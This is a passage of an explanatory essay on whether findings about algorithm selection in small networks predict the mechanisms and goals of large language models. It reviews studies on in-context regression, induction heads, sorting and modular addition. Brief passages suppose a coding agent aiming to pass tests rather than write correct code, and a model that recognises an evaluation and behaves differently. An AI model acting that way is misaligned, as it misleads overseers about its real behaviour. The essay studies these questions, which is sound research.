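# Whether algorithm selection in toy tasks predicts the mechanisms and goals of frontier models

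## What algorithm selection is, and what it would mean for a toy result to transfer

To train a neural network on examples, a program called an optimiser adjusts the network's numerical weights a little at a time until its outputs match the desired ones. Usually several different procedures would match the same examples, and the examples alone do not determine which one the network learns. *Algorithm selection* is the process by which training leads to one of them. Researchers have studied it mostly in *toy tasks*, small synthetic problems whose possible solutions a person can list and tell apart. For some of these tasks, they have begun to use the training conditions to predict which solution a network will learn. One hope is that these predictions also hold for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A more ambitious hope is that the same reasoning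 could forecast which goals or habits of conduct training will give an AI system, before its makers release it.

### Seven plus five

A network learning to add two digits might be trained only on pairs that sum to 9 or less, which make up 55 of the 100 possible pairs. Ordinary addition fits all 55, and so does addition modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of the sum. The two rules disagree on all 45 remaining pairs. For 7 + 5, for example, ordinary addition gives 12 and addition modulo 10 gives 2.

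More testing of the usual kind doesn't help. If the experimenter trains on 40 of the 55 pairs and keeps fifteen back for a test, the test will catch a network that has merely memorised a table of answers, but both kinds of addition get full marks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) has a general definition for this situation. Write the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on the training distribution $P$ as

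$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors whose $R_P$ is about equally low. This is a problem when those predictors give different answers on inputs from another distribution. Inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as 7 + 5, are *out of distribution*.

When the data fit both rules, other factors determine which one the network learns. Sometimes the architecture is enough. If the network has two input numbers and one output number, with only a weighted sum in between, the only weights that fit are 1 and 1, so it outputs 12. If it instead has ten output labels, 0 to 9, it cannot output 12. Most real cases are less clear-cut, and the starting weights and the optimiser matter too. *Inductive bias* means everything in the architecture, optimiser and initialisation that favours some fitting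 solutions over others. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the candidate solutions as present in the network from the start and competing for limited resources. The paper rightly puts the word "choose" in quotation marks, since nothing in the process deliberates.

The algorithm a network learns doesn't have to be the one that fits the training data best. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), cites a theory of Bayesian learning which predicts that a simpler, less accurate solution can sometimes beat an accurate but complex one. On that theory, even if a few training pairs had sums above 9, a network could still learn addition modulo 10 and get those pairs wrong, provided that was the simpler solution for that network.

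So far the rivals differ in *behaviour*, the outputs that a network gives for its inputs. An *algorithm* is the step-by-step procedure that produces those outputs, and two different algorithms can produce identical behaviour. One way to add two digits modulo 10 is to add them normally and subtract 10 if the result has two digits. Another is to use a dial marked 0 to 9. To add 7 and 5, turn it from 0 by seven tenths of a full turn, then by five tenths, and read off the digit where it stops. The two methods agree on all hundred pairs of digits, so testing a network on sums can't show which one it uses. To find out, researchers have to examine its *mechanism*, the parts of the network that carry out the algorithm. Networks sometimes learn the less familiar kind of algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that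 learned modular addition by a Fourier transform strategy, which is related to the dial method and which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Much of the modular addition literature is about algorithms that compute the same sums in different ways. To predict a model's behavior, we need cases like the 12-or-2 example, where the candidate algorithms give different answers on new inputs.

### Inside a language model

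The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to that list twice. First its *attention heads* fetch information from the positions of other tokens, and then an *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of the ordinary kind) transforms what it finds at each position separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write this as

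$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. On the prompt "7 + 5 =", attention heads might bring the two digits over to the equals sign, and MLP layers might combine them there. Since each component adds its output to a shared stream, an experimenter can measure the contribution of a single head, or delete it, and see what changes.

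A toy network is usually trained once on one task, while a language model is trained in several stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good replies to users' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns each attempt a reward, and the updates make the kinds of output that were rewarded more likely. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Selection late in training may therefore mean strengthening something the model already has, which has no obvious counterpart in a toy network that learns addition from random weights.

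### Probes and interventions

Claims about mechanisms rest on stronger or weaker evidence. The weaker kind comes from *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a network's *activations*, the numbers inside it while it processes an input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network that adds by the dial method still has both digits in its activations, so a probe could well learn to read off whether their sum passed 9, even though the method doesn't use that fact. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, and I would want any claim about a model's goals to rest on the stronger kind of evidence.

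*Causal interventions*, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes the output, are the stronger evidence. In *patching*, the new activations come from another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model reads "the capital of France is" while the researcher copies in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If copying them at one place changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that place carries information about which country the prompt names. The patch reveals nothing about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. For the adder, a claim about the algorithm implies precise predictions. If the network uses a dial, rotating its activations by an extra tenth of a turn should change an answer of 2 into 3 and an answer of 9 into 0.

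Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that an experiment may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. When a researcher disables one component, other parts of the network may also compensate, making that component look unimportant when it isn't. One successful patch supports the claim that a component contributes, but a claim about the algorithm needs a set of successful patches that tested predictions that could have failed.

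### Four things that could carry over

Sharkey and colleagues think small, well-studied networks can be useful in the way fruit flies and mice are to biologists, but they warn that focusing on toy models may encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. Simon and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they count solvable idealised settings among the lines of work from which such a theory is emerging. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a toy result can transfer in several senses.

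Even "the same circuit" (a circuit being a group of components that together do one job) needs a definition. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so matching head numbers are not evidence that two circuits are the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes that circuits might correspond in function, position in the network, the point in training at which they appear, connections to other parts, and the region of weight space they occupy. Circuits can match in some of these respects and not others. In open models of 14 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, Trott found that heads attending to the preceding token appeared at about the same point in training, but their position varied a good deal more. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) makes a coarser distinction. Strong universality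 would mean that similarly trained models all develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality would mean that they share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The paper's experiments on small networks favoured the weak form.

Separating four levels of transfer helps with forecasting. Suppose, for illustration, that toy experiments had shown that networks switch from modular to ordinary addition once 5% of the training pairs sum to more than 9.

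| Level | Claim about the large model | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | It encodes digits as positions on a dial | Its activations for 0 to 9 lie in order around a circle | They form another pattern, or an untrained model has the same circle |
| Mechanism | It adds by turning the dial | An added tenth of a turn changes 2 to 3 and 9 to 0 | The circle exists, but turning it leaves the answers alone |
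| Selection rule | More sums above 9 in training favour ordinary addition | New runs with more such sums switch to ordinary addition | The share rises and the algorithm stays, or switches the wrong way |
| Numerical forecast | The switch comes at 5% | A forecast that precedes the run lands within its stated error | The switch comes, but at 40% |

A large model could follow the same selection rule as a toy model but use quite different mechanisms, or it could have the toy mechanism for reasons unrelated to the toy rule. Representations and mechanisms are easier to check because one trained model is enough, whereas testing a selection rule requires new training runs under altered conditions. Unfortunately, a forecast of goals would have to rely on the selection rule. Finding dial-like representations of numbers in a large model, however striking, gives little support for predicting what another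 training run will produce.

### The argument from toy tasks to goals

A *goal*, in what follows, is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards across varied situations, including new ones. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, which need not involve pursuing an outcome. Politeness is a disposition; keeping the user talking, by whatever means works, is a goal. The argument then runs:

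1. In toy tasks, the algorithm that training selects is predictable.
2. The prediction carries over to large pretrained models.
3. Training selects goals and dispositions in the same sense in which it selects algorithms.
4. So toy results can inform forecasts of goals.

Premise 3 is appealing because of cases structured like the 7 + 5 example. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can do well in training by aiming either to write correct code or to pass the tests, and these aims lead to different behaviour only where a test is wrong. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model competently pursues, out of distribution, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

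*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems aim at, turns this resemblance into a theory. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, and "implicit priors", the essay's term for other influences such as simplicity or the effects of pretraining, affect which of the successful patterns prevail. This is close to fit plus inductive bias. But the essay treats a motivation as a way of modelling input-output behaviour and doesn't claim that the AI contains a mechanism structured like one, whereas identifying an algorithm requires a claim about the internal mechanism.

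Even if premise 2 holds fully, so that every rule found in a toy task also governs how the largest models do arithmetic, premise 3 could still fail. A model might have no goal that holds across situations, only habits tied to particular contexts, and then training would have no single goal to select. Selection might also work differently for goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as eliciting and refining one of them. Selecting an existing character may follow different rules from building one kind of adder rather than another. A follow-up to the behavioural selection essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, also says that the theory leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motivations. A system that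 reasons at length about its own aims might revise them, a process with no counterpart in an adder.

The opposite failure is also possible. Training might select goals as it selects algorithms, but under rules that appear only in large models, so toy tasks would not reveal them.

Each premise can also be partly true. Researchers may be able to predict the selected algorithm for one architecture on one task, or for many architectures and tasks. The predicted direction of an effect may carry over to frontier models, but not its size. A narrow disposition such as flattery may follow algorithm-like rules even if broad, long-term goals do not. "Inform" can mean anything from suggesting a hypothesis worth testing to predicting the goal in advance.

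### Why researchers cannot simply look

The direct check would be to examine the internals of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general models of its time, and see which algorithm training selected. Outsiders mostly cannot do this, because probes and patches need access to activations, and companies that offer their models as a service usually give access only to the outputs. Most published work on mechanisms is therefore about open models of moderate size.

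Developers have the access but still face difficulties. The 7 + 5 test works because the experimenter knows exactly what the training data lacked. Pretraining text covers much of the public web, including 7 + 5, so it is hard to find a question that is certainly new to the model. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the pretraining text can inflate the model's score. Testing a selection rule would also require repeating training with one condition changed, and frontier runs cost far too much to repeat dozens of times.

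When researchers test a model's goals, the model may recognise the evaluation and behave differently, which would make good behaviour in the test poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This mostly doesn't happen with arithmetic. Examining the model's mechanism would avoid the problem if the tools were good enough, but most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a goal affects behaviour over long sequences of actions. A toy adder is far easier to study because it has only 55 training pairs and researchers can retrain it many times from new starting weights.

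## How training chooses between algorithms in small controlled tasks

Premise 1 is that researchers can predict which algorithm training selects in a toy task. Much of the evidence comes from small transformers trained for *in-context learning*, which means performing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

### Two ways to answer a regression prompt

In the standard regression set-up, the experimenter draws some slopes at random and keeps them fixed throughout training. Each training prompt uses one of those slopes, $w$, and lists a few pairs of numbers $x$ and $y$, where $y$ is $wx$ plus random noise. The prompt then gives a new $x$, and the network must predict its $y$. (The experiments use a vector for $x$, simplified here to a single number.) The number of slopes, $D$, is called the *task diversity*.

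An ideal statistician could handle these prompts in two ways. The *memorising predictor* assumes that the slope is one of the $D$ slopes seen in training, and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt. The *generalising predictor* assumes that the slope comes from the whole family, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, their estimates are

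$$\hat w_M=\frac{\sum_{d} w_d\,e^{-\sum_c (y_c-w_d x_c)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{d} e^{-\sum_c (y_c-w_d x_c)^2/2\sigma^2}},\qquad \hat w_G=\frac{\sum_c x_c y_c}{\sum_c x_c^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt shows only $y = 2.5$ at $x = 1$. Slope 1 misses that point by 1.5 and slope 3 misses it by 0.5, so the memorising predictor gives them weights of about 27% and 73% and estimates a slope of about 2.46. The generalising predictor, which does not use the training slopes, shrinks 2.5 halfway towards zero and estimates 1.25.

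Each estimate is the best possible under its own assumption, so the memorising predictor does better on average on prompts from the training tasks. But it can fail badly on a new task. If the true slope is −1 and the prompt contains ten points with $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, the generalising predictor estimates −0.91, while the memorising one estimates 1, the nearest slope among its training tasks.

The memorising predictor also chooses between slope 1 and slope 3 separately for each prompt. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied this kind of choice in *Selective Induction Heads*, where trained transformers used the prompt to determine how far back to look for the relevant token. Algorithm selection happens earlier, when training determines which predictor the network resembles. That resemblance doesn't determine the network's internal procedure, since other researchers have described in-context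 regression as gradient descent carried out by the layers.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of regression tasks used to train transformers. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe the outcome as a threshold in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Below a critical number of tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, and above it like the generalising one. Raventós and colleagues call the learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the memorising predictor, which is Bayes-optimal for the training data.

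This was puzzling because the memorising predictor fits the training data better, yet training still produces the generalising one. In the 7 + 5 example, by contrast, the two kinds of addition fit the data equally well. Other experiments added to the puzzle by showing that the generalising behaviour can be transient, meaning that a network learns it and then loses it after much more training.

### Loss against complexity

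Wurgaft and colleagues model training as if a Bayesian observer were weighing two hypotheses, the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$. The network's output is then a blend,

$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G,$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and $\eta$ is the log of the odds in favour of memorising. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks,

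$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

The first term is the evidence for memorising. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is the number of *effective examples*. Real networks learn less from each successive example, whereas an ideal observer would learn the full amount from every one. The formula accounts for this by assuming that loss falls as a power of training time, with exponent $\alpha$.

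The second term, the penalty for complexity, is shorthand for $\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the researchers estimated it by writing each predictor in Python, compressing the code and any stored data with four standard compression programs, and taking the smallest result. Only the memorising predictor's length grows with task diversity, because it has to include a table of all $D$ tasks.

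Suppose the memorising predictor has a loss advantage of 0.02 nats per effective example (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and an extra complexity penalty of 400 nats. The two terms cancel after 20,000 effective examples, where the network's output should be an even blend. Around that point, the memorising predictor's weight rises abruptly, from less than 2% at 19,800 effective examples to more than 98% at 20,200.

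This accounts for both puzzles. Early in training there is little evidence, the penalty dominates, and the simpler generalising predictor prevails despite its worse fit. The evidence keeps accumulating, though, and eventually it outweighs a fixed penalty. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time of the switch,

$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty from 400 to 800 nats would quadruple the training needed. Adding tasks to the mixture should therefore delay the switch more than proportionally, and the switch may never happen if the two predictors come to give nearly the same outputs. On this account, the apparent threshold in task diversity depends largely on when the experimenter stops training. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the earlier claim that networks trained on highly diverse tasks only move closer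 to the generalising predictor. In their runs, even those networks drifted slowly towards memorising.

They tested the formula on three tasks. The first was in-context regression. In the second, the network sees coloured balls drawn from one of $D$ urns and predicts the next colour, either by recognising the urn or by counting the colours so far and adding one to each count. In the third, the prompt shows items with labels and then a noisy copy of one item, which the network can label from memory or by copying its label from the prompt. The transformers were tiny, with a hidden width of 64, and most trained for 100,000 steps on between 4 and 4,096 tasks.

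For each version of a task, the checkpoints from 11 training runs form a grid of training times and task diversities. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs on 80% of the grid and held back the other 20%. They did this for 72 grids, which varied in network width, prompt length and task dimension. The formula's predictions reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression (1 would be perfect), a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns. Fitting the blend separately at every point would have required more than 900 parameters for many grids.

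The formula summarises 900 numbers with three, which is impressive, and it fits too well for flexibility to explain the fit. But the three numbers come from networks that have already been trained, and they change with the set-up. For example, $\beta$ fell exponentially as Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP layers, so wider networks memorised more. Someone with a new architecture would know the shape of the curve but would have to train some networks to find its position. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted and scored the formula only on prompts from the training tasks. They leave new tasks, where the two predictors differ most, to future work.

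The prediction about transience extended further beyond the original data. To see the switch at high diversity, the researchers trained for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million steps on 512, gradually lowering the learning rate. As predicted, the time to the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of urns. But the last two switches deviated from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula implied.

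### A race between circuits

The formula leaves out how the network gets from one predictor to the other. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives evidence that this route affects the outcome. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 to predict the next state in sequences from *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew $K$ such tables before training and kept them fixed.

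In this task, a network can either identify which training chain produced the prompt or estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone. With either approach, it can use the frequency of each state or of each transition. In the sequence A B A B A B A, A makes up four sevenths of the states, so a predictor based on state frequencies gives A a slightly higher probability. A predictor based on transitions gives B the higher probability, because B has followed every A so far. These two choices give four ideal predictors. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's outputs with each of them throughout training, and found the four phases that Park, Lubana and colleagues had mapped in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024).

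Every network began by generalising from state frequencies. What came next depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | After the opening phase |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorising, at first by state frequencies and gradually by transitions |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | An abrupt change to generalising from transitions, then a drift into memorising by transitions |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalising from transitions, apparently for good |

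The abrupt change happens when the network forms an *induction head*, a pair of attention layers, first described in language models, that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and reads what followed them. The researchers located the boundary at 94 chains by checking whether this circuit had formed. They then trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed an induction head quickly, others had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. At the boundary, knowing the data and the architecture isn't enough to predict which algorithm a given run will learn.

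Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary as a race between circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. The circuit that predicts better early in training gains more influence over the output and so receives a larger share of the weight updates. A small early lead can therefore stop another circuit from developing, even one that would eventually have predicted better.

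The researchers tested this with two interventions. In the first, they slowed only the weight updates that build the first half of the induction head, without changing the data or the network's computations, and the boundary roughly doubled. In the second, they sped up memorising by feeding the identity of the current chain into the second MLP layer, and the boundary rose about tenfold. A race would raise the boundary in both cases.

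The effect of the first intervention is hard to explain purely as a balance between loss and complexity. Slowing some of the updates changes neither the loss of the ideal predictors nor the length of their programs, so the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could fit the shift only if its parameters were refitted. Refitting is allowed, since $\beta$ is meant to capture how difficult a predictor is for a particular network to implement, but the formula then explains less.

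The upper boundary seems to have a different cause. To memorise, the network averages information about neighbouring pairs of states into a single vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers patched in this vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain's table. They argue that above some number of chains, the later layers can no longer turn such vectors into the right table. No run showed this limit directly. The figure of 7,000 comes from fitting a curve to the time networks spent generalising before they memorised, and an extrapolation from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000. The loss-complexity formula has no such limit and predicts that networks will eventually memorise wherever memorising keeps a loss advantage. Finding out which account is right would take extremely long runs.

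### When the data favour a shortcut

Someone choosing training data would find it more useful to have a number, computed from the data alone, that predicts which algorithm the network will learn. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives one for a simple copying task. A trigger token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and after the second trigger the network must output the token that followed the first.

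In each training sequence, the answer is the token right after the first trigger, and the number of random tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. When $\ell = 3$, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. A network can solve the task with an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it, or with a positional shortcut, which copies from position 5 whenever the second trigger is at position 9. Both methods are right on every training sequence. If the first trigger moves to position 2 and the second stays at position 9, the answer moves to position 3, but a network using the shortcut still copies from position 5.

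The choice depends on how varied $\ell$ is in training. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with length $\ell$, the *max-sum ratio* is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A low ratio favours the induction head. At the start of training, attention spreads evenly over the sequence, so longer sequences contribute less to the first update, hence the division by $\ell$. The shortcut needs a separate association for each length (position 9 with 5, position 11 with 6), so even the strongest association gets its signal from sequences of only one length. The induction head uses the same association at every length, so the contributions from all lengths add up. $R$ compares the strongest positional signal with that total.

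If $\ell$ is always 3, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, $R$ falls to 0.27. Six equally likely lengths from 13 to 18 give 0.20, so longer sequences help even when the range is no wider. More kinds of trigger make induction harder to learn, because the network needs an association for each one and the induction signal is split among them. Kawata and colleagues proved that the threshold for $R$ falls in inverse proportion to the number of triggers. They also derived the training distribution that meets this condition with the least compute, assuming compute grows with the square of the length. For three triggers, it uses lengths 1, 2 and 3 with shares of one sixth, one third and one half, which makes $R$ exactly one third.

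The proof covers a single-layer model that takes one large update to each of two weight matrices. The model's input includes the identity of the preceding token, which an induction head's first layer normally supplies. The theory therefore describes a choice, made at the first step, between learning a shortcut and learning the rest of an induction head. It determines how the threshold scales, but not the constant factor.

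The experiments suggest that the direction of the effect is robust. In the single-layer model, wider ranges of $\ell$ raised accuracy on sequences with a displaced trigger, though this improvement was harder to achieve with more triggers. Kawata and colleagues then used a standard optimiser to train all the weights of an ordinary three-layer transformer together, on ranges that started between 4 and 20 and ended as high as 40. Greater variety again improved accuracy on the displaced sequences and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, but the transition was less sharp.

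### Two ways to sort

In all these tasks the experimenter changes the outcome mainly by changing the data. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed, including the order of the training examples, and varied only the starting weights. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. All the networks they compared sorted such lists perfectly.

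The researchers then deleted the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, others got almost no lists right, and very few fell in between. The paper calls the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. The single-stage networks failed on lists much longer than 16, while the two-stage networks sorted them almost perfectly.

The difference seems to come from numbers that are close together. In training, each list has sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 128, which are about 7 or 8 apart on average, so neighbours such as 40 and 41 are uncommon. Longer lists have smaller gaps, and a list of all 128 numbers has no gap larger than 1. Single-stage networks fail on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but ordinary tests hardly ever include such runs. In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second mostly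 handles larger ones. The first layer also seems to pass on a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search.

When both layers' starting weights had a scale of 0.01, 26% of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. The researchers suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger updates and develops first, so the other layer may never be needed. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the task used numbers up to 64, but most were two-stage when it used numbers up to 512. Widening the network made two-stage solutions less common, and they appeared in every seed at width 32 but in none at width 80.

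Changing one layer's starting scale by 30% raised the share of two-stage networks from about a quarter to all of them. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, if it applied here, would not explain this change. Both kinds of network reach nearly zero training loss, so neither has a loss advantage, and under the formula complexity alone would determine which one is learned. But the length of a sorting program doesn't depend on the starting weights of the network that learns it.

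Networks that used both layers generalised better at sorting, but when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler, single-stage networks coped better with longer lists. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers lay close to the minimum, which is rare among 16 numbers and common in long lists. A third task, making change greedily from a set of coins, gave results similar to sorting, but with a weaker link between the type of solution and generalisation. Simplicity alone therefore didn't predict which solution would generalise better, even across closely related tasks, which is a reason to doubt arguments that rely only on simplicity, including arguments about goals.

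### Forecasts and fits

Algorithm selection can be "predictable" in several senses. A formula may describe finished runs very well but be of little use for predicting the next one. The four studies differ in how much researchers have to learn from trained networks before they can make a prediction.

| Study | Available before training | Taken from trained networks | Checked on |
|---|---|---|---|
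| Wurgaft and colleagues | Form of the rule; loss and program length of both predictors | Three parameters for each set-up | Held-back parts of the same grids; some longer runs |
| Gibson and colleagues | Reasons to expect a race; a theory of when induction heads form | Both boundaries | Interventions on the speed of each circuit; runs with other sequence lengths |
| Kawata and colleagues | The max-sum ratio and how its threshold scales | Where the switch falls in a given network | One-layer and three-layer runs |
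| Gatmiry and colleagues | That one attention layer could suffice | Both solution types and how often each occurs | 100 seeds in each condition |

Kawata and colleagues come closest to a forecast in the strict sense. Anyone can compute $R$ for two copying-task datasets and predict which is more likely to produce an induction head, but without the missing constant, they can't predict whether either will.

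Gibson and colleagues also predicted in advance how quickly a transformer would form an induction head. They reduced the transformer to a version with eight adjustable numbers plus its preferences for particular positions, and worked out how two small statistical biases in the sequences push it towards an induction head. The theory implied that the time to form one should grow roughly as $n/\log n$ for sequences of length $n$. It also implied that disturbing a single state near the end of each sequence should slow the growth of one half of the circuit from linear in time to quadratic. Both predictions held in the reduced model, and the first also held in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP layer. The researchers say the theory doesn't capture the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings, which are what practitioners mostly use.

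The sorting study supports a different kind of forecast, based on repeated runs. All 100 runs at a starting scale of 0.013 were two-stage, so another run of the same kind very likely will be too. At the even starting scale, we can forecast only that about one run in four will be two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether a run's outcome can be predicted early in training. Extrapolation can fail even within the task, because the share of two-stage runs doesn't rise or fall steadily with the length of the training lists.

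Premise 1 therefore holds best for proportions and directions of change within one set-up. It holds less well for the point at which a switch occurs, and least well for a single run near a boundary.

### Who lists the candidates

Researchers can evaluate the loss-complexity formula only for predictors they have already written down, because its two terms are a predictor's loss advantage and its program length. An algorithm they haven't listed gets no weight, even if the network is using it.

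The two predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues compared, one memorising and one generalising, may not cover the start of training. Early regression networks may simply predict the average every time. The researchers therefore left out the first stretch of training, up to the point where a blend of the two predictors described the network well enough. They set that point by a rule of thumb. The problem is clearer in the Markov-chain task, where every network starts by predicting from state frequencies. Listing only the two predictors based on transitions would misdescribe that phase.

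The two candidates that Wurgaft and colleagues chose follow from the set-up. One is the best predictor for the tasks in the training set, and the other is the best for the family those tasks came from. They expect that adding the choice of statistic would cover the Markov chains too. This seems right for toy tasks, where the experimenter wrote the program that generates the data, but nobody has such a program for pretraining text.

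Gatmiry and colleagues found the two kinds of sorting network by deleting parts of trained ones, without a list of possible solutions beforehand. This method can find solutions that nobody had thought of, but the number of kinds it finds depends on the test. On random lists, deleting the second attention layer splits the networks cleanly into two groups. When the next number is exactly 1 larger, most two-stage networks still work after the deletion and a minority don't, so the two-stage group contains at least two varieties. In the coin task, the networks spread out along a range, so there may be no definite number of types to list.

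Networks that show all the same behaviours can still use different mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head. All four phases still appeared when the network was wide enough. The circuit that normally memorises chains had also learned to generalise from transitions, by encoding the prompt's statistics in its summary vector. This circuit and the induction-head circuit can make the same predictions on sequences from new chains, much as the two ways of adding modulo 10 give the same answers.

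## From modular addition to arithmetic in language models

Premise 2 is that findings about toy networks carry over to large pretrained models. Arithmetic is a good test of this premise because researchers have reverse-engineered addition in both small networks and language models. The small networks use a version of the dial.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights. Other researchers later named this method the *Clock* algorithm.

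On a clock face with the months 30° apart, January is at 30° and December is at the top, at 360°. August is at 240°. Six months is half a turn, or 180°, so the month six months after August is at 240° + 180° = 420°. This is one full turn plus 60°, which is the position of February.

A network stores each number as a point on the circle, which means as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to work out the cosine and sine of the total from those of the two inputs:

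$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here $w$ is the angle for one unit, which is 30° for months. August has the coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and six months has (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ as $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

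The network that added modulo 113 represented numbers as angles, and adding 1 to a number turned its angle by $360k/113$ degrees. The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, and the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer. Internal directions that encode a number this way, as sines and cosines with particular periods, are called *Fourier features*.

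Interventions support this account. Deleting the five key frequencies lowered the network's performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. The loss should have risen if the network had been using a different method.

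### Grokking

The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

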